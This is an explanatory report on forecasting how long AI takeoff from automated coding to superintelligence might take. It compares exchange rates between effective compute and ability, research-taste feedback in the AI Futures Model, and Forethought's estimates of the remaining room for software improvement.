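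AISI also estimated the best models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. The horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that the horizon with 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. Using 20 times as many tokens therefore lengthened the horizon about as much as 13 months of new models would at that pace.

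*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates using more compute relative to what a person would cost from using more compute because the task is larger. AISI's results suggest that much of the gain from extra tokens comes from larger tasks, so they don't show that the tokens made the models a year smarter. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a low token limit is like making a person stop work after an hour. Raising the limit lets a model finish long tasks that it may already have had the skill to do.

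### The budget at which people become the better choice

METR compares spending on AI with spending on people using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past entries. It then ran six AI models on the problem, spending up to $10,000 per run, including experiments.

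GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, $3,300, and made training about 1.5% faster by the end of its run. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labor would have made training about 4% faster.

The dollar figures depend heavily on that rate. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Developers have also released stronger models since. The shape of the curves is more informative for a forecaster. The agents found some cheap improvements and then progressed much more slowly, while people kept improving the program at a steady cost.

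Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. A second robot of the same height finds most of those apples gone. The forum version, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, states that two agents are not as good as two humans, even though one agent can be as good as one human. On this account, a company that already runs many copies needs better models or better software around them, the equivalent of taller robots.

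The speedrun also shows that a large workforce would need compute for experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its agents used experiments wastefully, but a company with 4 billion parallel workers would still have to divide a limited number of chips among their experiments.

The expenditure horizon stops working once AI is the better buy at every budget, because the human and AI curves no longer cross. A forecaster can still compare what a person and an AI would each cost to reach the same result. That comparison only works for results people can achieve, so it can't measure the whole distance to superintelligence.

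### Why an exchange rate needs a thinking budget

One score describes a model well enough if that score stops rising after a small amount of thinking. If it keeps rising, the model's ability and the exchange rate both vary with the thinking budget. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do. The table uses made-up scores that follow this pattern, for two models 1 OOM of training apart.

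| Thinking budget | Older model (SDs above the median) | Newer model (SDs above the median) | SDs per OOM | OOMs needed for 10 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small for both | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Large for both | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Small for the older, large for the newer | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The first two rows are fair comparisons, but they give distances that differ by 5 OOMs. The last row is not, because part of its gain came from longer thinking rather than training. A forecaster using published scores can easily attribute the whole gain to training, because developers often let their newest models think for longer. She could also count the same compute twice by using the high rate and then assuming that the company would run extra copies on the same chips.

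The comparison must also specify a time budget for the humans, since people do better with more time too. METR finds that agents currently tend to beat people when both have small budgets and lose when both have large ones. The same AI could therefore outperform the best human on an hour-long task and fall below the median professional on a month-long one. The exams behind Greenblatt's rate last a few hours at most, while a research project can take months.

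## From distance to takeoff duration

A forecaster can use an exchange rate to convert a gap in ability into a distance in effective compute, and then convert that distance into a length of time. The table does this for the 10 SDs between the best member of a profession of two million and the AI Futures Project's bar for superintelligence. The three rates are Greenblatt's overall figure, the top of his range for games and the top of his range for human brains.

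| Exchange rate (SDs per OOM) | Distance (OOMs) | Years at 1.2 OOMs a year | Years at 6 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Both speeds come from Redwood Research. The lower is Greenblatt's estimate of ordinary progress, and the higher is his median guess for the first year after full automation.

Research at today's pace with the returns seen in brains would take 1.4 years, the same as automated research with the returns seen in exams. A forecaster who knew exactly how much automation would speed up research could therefore still be wrong about the duration by a factor of five.

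Greenblatt's figure of 6 OOMs covers only the first year. At the two higher rates, AI passes the bar within that year. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, it still has 2.3 OOMs to go when the year ends, so the 1.4 years in the top row assumes the same pace continues into the second year. The AI in his scenario also starts as much as 1 SD below the best human, which at 1.2 SDs per OOM adds as much as 0.8 OOMs, or about seven weeks.

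### When research speeds itself up

The pace of progress probably won't stay constant. Each gain in effective compute produces better AI researchers, which should make the next gain faster, but the easiest discoveries also run out. The AI Futures Model compares these two effects, and the condition for progress to accelerate can be derived in a few steps.

Suppose that a company's supply of chips is fixed and AI already does all the coding. The company can then make progress only by improving its software efficiency, *S*, the factor by which its methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Two numbers determine what happens next:

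- *m* is how many times AI's research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With fixed chips, taste is then proportional to *S*^*m*.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *S* doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 2^*β* times as much research effort.

In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. If that rate is constant, effort is proportional to taste, and:

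> Growth rate of *S* ∝ taste ÷ *S*^*β* ∝ *S*^(*m* − *β*)

Progress therefore accelerates if *m* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. With made-up values of 0.5 for *m* and 0.3 for *β*, doubling *S* makes taste 1.41 times as good, while the next improvement takes 1.23 times as much effort, so progress is about 15% faster. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity, because the equations reach infinite efficiency in a finite time.

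The exchange rate determines *m*. A doubling of effective compute is 0.30 OOMs, and a standard deviation that multiplies taste by about 1.5 is 0.61 doublings of taste:

> *m* = SDs per OOM × 0.30 × 0.61

This gives 0.22, 0.73 and 1.1 for the three rates in the table.

A forecaster can take *β* from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 results. In the median case, each doubling of taste would take 20% longer than the one before if nothing else changed. The group calculates this from two numbers, 0.315 and 0.248, which fit the derivation above if they are *β* and *m* respectively. An *m* of 0.248 corresponds to about 1.35 SDs per OOM, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. The break-even rate, where *m* also equals 0.315, is about 1.7 SDs per OOM.

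The time needed to cover a distance of *D* OOMs, starting at a speed of *v* OOMs a year, is then:

> Years = (1 − 10^(−(*m* − *β*)*D*)) ÷ (2.3 × (*m* − *β*) × *v*)

The next table starts all three cases at 6 OOMs a year.

| Exchange rate (SDs per OOM) | *m* | Length of each doubling of taste compared with the last | Duration at a constant pace | Duration with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 35% longer | 1.4 years | 4.0 years |
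| 4 | 0.73 | 33% shorter | 5 months | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 1.1 | 39% shorter | 3 months | 1 month |

A higher exchange rate shortens the distance and makes AI progress accelerate along the way. Without feedback, takeoff takes five times as long at the lowest rate as at the highest, and with feedback the ratio rises to about 45.

The top row is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out growth in compute, and companies will keep buying chips. By the end of those four years, progress has slowed from 6 OOMs a year to about 1, and growth in compute would add a good deal to that.

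The bottom rows are too optimistic, since a company can't train a new generation of models instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Progress can still be faster than exponential even if it doesn't. So *m* being greater than *β* is a reason to expect acceleration, but not to believe a figure of one month.

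A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. Forethought tested this in its model by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. The company then needed one more doubling of software to double its pace, but the chance of getting at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

Using one exchange rate for both effects is another simplification. The feedback depends on how quickly AI gains research taste, while the distance depends on the last important skill to become superhuman. If AI gains taste at 2 SDs per OOM but its weakest skill improves at only 0.8 SDs per OOM, research could keep accelerating, but the distance would still be 12.5 OOMs.

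### What the AI Futures Model forecasts

The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different parameter values. In December 2025, with Eli Lifland's settings, *m* was greater than *β* in 38% of the simulations. In the median simulation, getting from Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence took about five years. This includes a stage that the tables above leave out, when AI can do all the coding but people still have better research taste.

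In the median case, takeoff lasts only five years, even though each doubling of taste takes longer than the last. This seems to be mainly because, in the model, the company's compute keeps growing. Coding automation also helps somewhat, but less and less as experiments become the bottleneck.

Both of the group's lead forecasters expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, with medians of 2 years for Lifland and 1.5 for Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within one year only slightly, from 26% to 30%, but raised the three-year chance from 43% to 60%. The AI Futures Project explains that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer than software research, so they mostly affect takeoffs that would otherwise last several years. Companies with a huge supply of AI labor might also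 switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

These reasons are sensible, but Lifland cuts the median by more than half without a calculation to support the adjustment. The two-year figure therefore reflects his judgment about what the model misses and is not the model's own result.

The group's sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. The time from AC to superintelligence is very sensitive to the taste slope. Several other inputs can also stretch it beyond 6.5 years:

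- how far AI must go beyond the best AI researcher before it matches top experts in other fields
- how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
- how good an AC's research taste is when it arrives
- how fast software was improving in 2024
- how much research would slow down with a tenth of the compute for experiments
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor.

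The first of these changes the distance, and the second changes *m*. The last has a big effect mostly because nobody knows its value. The group's 90% range runs from 2 to about 200.

In the model, earlier takeoffs also tend to be faster. Successive doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the older AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027. This is partly because some parameters speed up progress both before and after that point, and partly because the group assumed that AI which gains coding skill quickly would also gain taste quickly. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster. If automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

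### Revisions during 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected time between the two milestones barely changed. That makes sense, because the new evidence was mainly about coding. METR's time horizons had grown faster than the group expected, and coding agents had become much more useful. This evidence doesn't show how much capability each additional OOM of effective compute adds above human level.

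In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, because a software improvement has no effect on AI's abilities until the company trains a model with it. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one.

A second change had the opposite effect. Lifland concluded from a forthcoming P-Zero Research evaluation of research taste that AI's taste was improving faster than he had thought. He raised his taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and his ratio of top to median researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, chose 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo already had a slope of 3 and a ratio of about 4.

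These slopes aren't in SDs per OOM, but a forecaster can still estimate the effect of the changes. The table assumes that *m* rises in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the ratio, and that *β* is 0.315 for everyone.

| Forecaster's settings | *m* | Length of each doubling of taste compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
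| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

The exact percentages aren't reliable because the forecasters may have different values for *β*. But a 30% difference between their slopes is enough to put them on opposite sides of the line between slowing down and speeding up, and the estimates from exams, games and brains differ by far more than that.

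The same evaluation is evidence about the level at which AI's taste starts. According to Halstead, preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks whose answers the evaluators could verify. But on the TASTE benchmark, Fable 5 was well behind experienced researchers. Verifiable tasks are easier to train on, so AI may well reach human level on those first.

Halstead also manually adjusted how long the model's simulations took to get from AC to AI that matches top experts. He gave each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, to allow for automated chip production. He gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months to allow for delays that a mathematical model might miss.

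All three forecasters now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so their takeoff durations exclude any delay from governments or companies deliberately slowing it down.

### Measuring the distance in years of human work

In the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured each step by the time human researchers would need without AI help, rather than in OOMs. They then ran a simulation in which AI's speed-up of the research rose gradually from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If people would need 14 years for a step and AI made the work 20 times as fast on average, the step would take about eight months.

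The estimate of human years still depends implicitly on the exchange rate. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the 10 SDs to superintelligence would take 6.9 years of ordinary progress. That includes growth in compute, which the AI 2027 method leaves out. If software accounts for half of progress, as Forethought assumes, software research alone would need about 14 years at that rate, or fewer than three at 6 SDs per OOM. A forecaster who guesses 14 years is therefore making roughly the same assumption about returns as one who chooses 1.2 SDs per OOM, though she may not realize it.

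The AI 2027 forecast has takeoff accelerating, with each doubling of AI's effect on research speed taking 64% to 78% as long as the previous one. The forecasters derived this range partly from their guess about how long people would need for the first step, from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, so a mistake in that guess would also affect the estimates for later steps.

In the newer model, the same doublings lengthen by 20% in the median case. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to its new estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. By the derivation above, with a *β* of 0.315, doublings that take 70% as long each time require an *m* of about 0.65, or 3.5 SDs per OOM. So the older forecast implied an exchange rate close to those from games and brains, while the newer one is close to the rate from exams.

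Forethought compares AI 2027 with its own model by converting the scenario into years of ordinary AI progress. AI 2027's median forecast is eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another five to superintelligence in every field. Tom Davidson estimates the first step at 6 OOMs, using Greenblatt's rule that each OOM improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20, and supposes the second might be another 4. At the ordinary pace of 1 OOM a year, those 10 OOMs would take ten years, which AI 2027 fits into 13 months. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than that.

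That makes AI 2027 look fairly extreme, in large part because of the conversion from SDs to OOMs. At 3.5 SDs per OOM, 10 SDs would take only 2.9 OOMs. Covering that distance in the same 13 months would require less than 3 OOMs a year, a speed Forethought considers quite likely.

The scenario's timing isn't independent support for the forecast. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mostly served to explain the team's reasoning. The team worked on the forecast late in the project, when making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting much of the story.

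### Whether software alone can cover the distance

All these durations depend on researchers continuing to find better methods. If software reaches its limits before AI reaches superintelligence, the remaining effective compute will have to come from more chips, at whatever pace companies can build and buy them.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much room for improvement remains. They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training this AI takes 10²⁸ operations. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, so human learning is about 4 OOMs more efficient than the AI's training. Allowing for uncertainty, they give a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

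Davidson and Houlden then list ways to learn more efficiently than a human does. People don't live long enough to see as much data as a brain of their size could use, and removing that limit might be worth 1 to 5 OOMs. Much of what people do see is irrelevant to AI research or badly explained. Brains also can't reuse the same connections in several places, the way AI models can. These and other gains add up to 4 to 14 OOMs, which they cut to 4 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The total is 6 to 16 OOMs.

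They mean this as room to raise ability with fixed training compute, which is the right measure for forecasting superintelligence. There might be much less room to train AI of the same ability with less compute. They treat every value between 6 and 16 as equally likely, which makes the chance that the room is smaller than the distance easy to calculate.

| Exchange rate (SDs per OOM) | Distance for 10 SDs (OOMs) | Chance that software alone falls short |
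|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 65% |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 23% |
| 1.7 or more | 6 or less | about 0% |

These chances are a little too low, because Davidson and Houlden's AI starts at the level of the average researcher at the company, while the 10 SDs count up from the best human. Davidson guesses that the best expert ranks about a hundred times higher than that starting level. This adds 1.5 OOMs at a factor of 20 per OOM, which raises the chance of falling short at 1.2 SDs per OOM from 23% to 39%.

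When software improvements can't cover the whole distance, the rest can take years. Suppose AI needs 8.3 OOMs and software can supply only 6. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, the missing 2.3 OOMs take nearly four years, however quickly automated researchers found the first 6. AI that designs chips and builds factories could shorten this, which is one of Lifland's reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than his model predicts.

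The estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs is mostly guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. It is also far larger than any gain on record. The biggest example they cite is a 2-OOM improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

One part of their estimate also depends on an exchange rate. They suggest that combining the best human genetic variants might add 100 IQ points, and they count this as at most 1 OOM. This is because they calculate that doubling the compute in a human's lifetime learning is worth about 30 points. That rate is equivalent to 6.6 SDs per OOM, slightly above the top of Greenblatt's range for brains. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the same 100 points would count as 5.6 OOMs. A low exchange rate therefore increases both the distance and the room for improvement, so the table probably overstates how often software falls short at low rates.

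Even with enough room, progress could start to slow well before software reaches its limits. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates while *r* is above 1. In their median estimate, *r* starts at 1.2, and it falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. With 11 OOMs of room, *r* drops below 1 after about 2 OOMs, and progress slows from then on.

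The starting value of 1.2 comes from several rough adjustments to a figure from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden raise this figure to 4 because better methods also make AI more capable and developers improve models after their main training. They then lower it because compute is fixed in their scenario and returns tend to diminish as a field matures.

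The largest upward adjustment is for the value of ability, measured by how many times a company would have to double its number of copies of a model to get the same benefit as training one with twice the effective compute. Including the saving in compute to run each copy, small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. With everything else unchanged, 1.7 would give a starting *r* of about 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5. As in the AI Futures Model, whether progress accelerates depends on how much ability an OOM adds and how much that ability is worth.

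Davidson and Houlden also assume that deploying such an AI would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Since software accounts for only half of ordinary progress and compute is held fixed, a factor of 8 means about four years of ordinary progress in one year.

Their simulations give about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes at least ten. If effective compute grows 10 times a year, these are 3 and 10 OOMs. Given the distances in the first table, AI would probably reach superintelligence within a year at 4 or 6 SDs per OOM. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the chance is probably between 20% and 40%. Two forecasters who accept the whole Forethought model can therefore disagree about whether a one-year takeoff is likely just because they use different exchange rates.

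### Extrapolating from the human range

Greenblatt's alternative unit, the gap between an AI company's median employee and its few best researchers, also gives a duration. If superintelligence is two more such gaps beyond the best researchers, a forecaster can calculate the duration from the time AI took to cross the first one:

> Duration (years) = 2 × crossing time ÷ years of ordinary progress made per year

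In the first example from Redwood Research, the crossing takes two years, and then five years of ordinary progress happen in one. AI would then reach the bar in 2 × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or about ten months.

In his second example, AI crosses the gap in one year of research at three times the old pace. The crossing therefore counts as three years at the old pace, and the duration rises to 1.2 years. Without this correction, the forecaster would use one year and get a duration of less than five months.

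This section's 10 SDs come from a larger population and equal about 3.3 of his 3-SD gaps. With a 10-SD threshold, his two examples give takeoff durations of 1.3 and 2 years.

To use the method, a forecaster would need to know when AI matched the median employee, when it automated research, and how much it sped up research in between. She would also have to estimate how fast automated research will go. No model met the standard for an ordinary employee in Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, so the first date was still unknown for that kind of work. By the time she has the dates, takeoff will already have begun, and a government would have little time to act on a forecast of ten months.

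The method's one advantage over all the exchange rates in the tables is that its evidence would come from the same systems, doing the same kind of work, just below the level where the forecast starts. It would still fail if returns fell sharply above the level of the best human. Returns didn't fall sharply in chess, but people wrote the programs throughout, so chess provides no test of the guess that automated research will bring five years of progress in one year.
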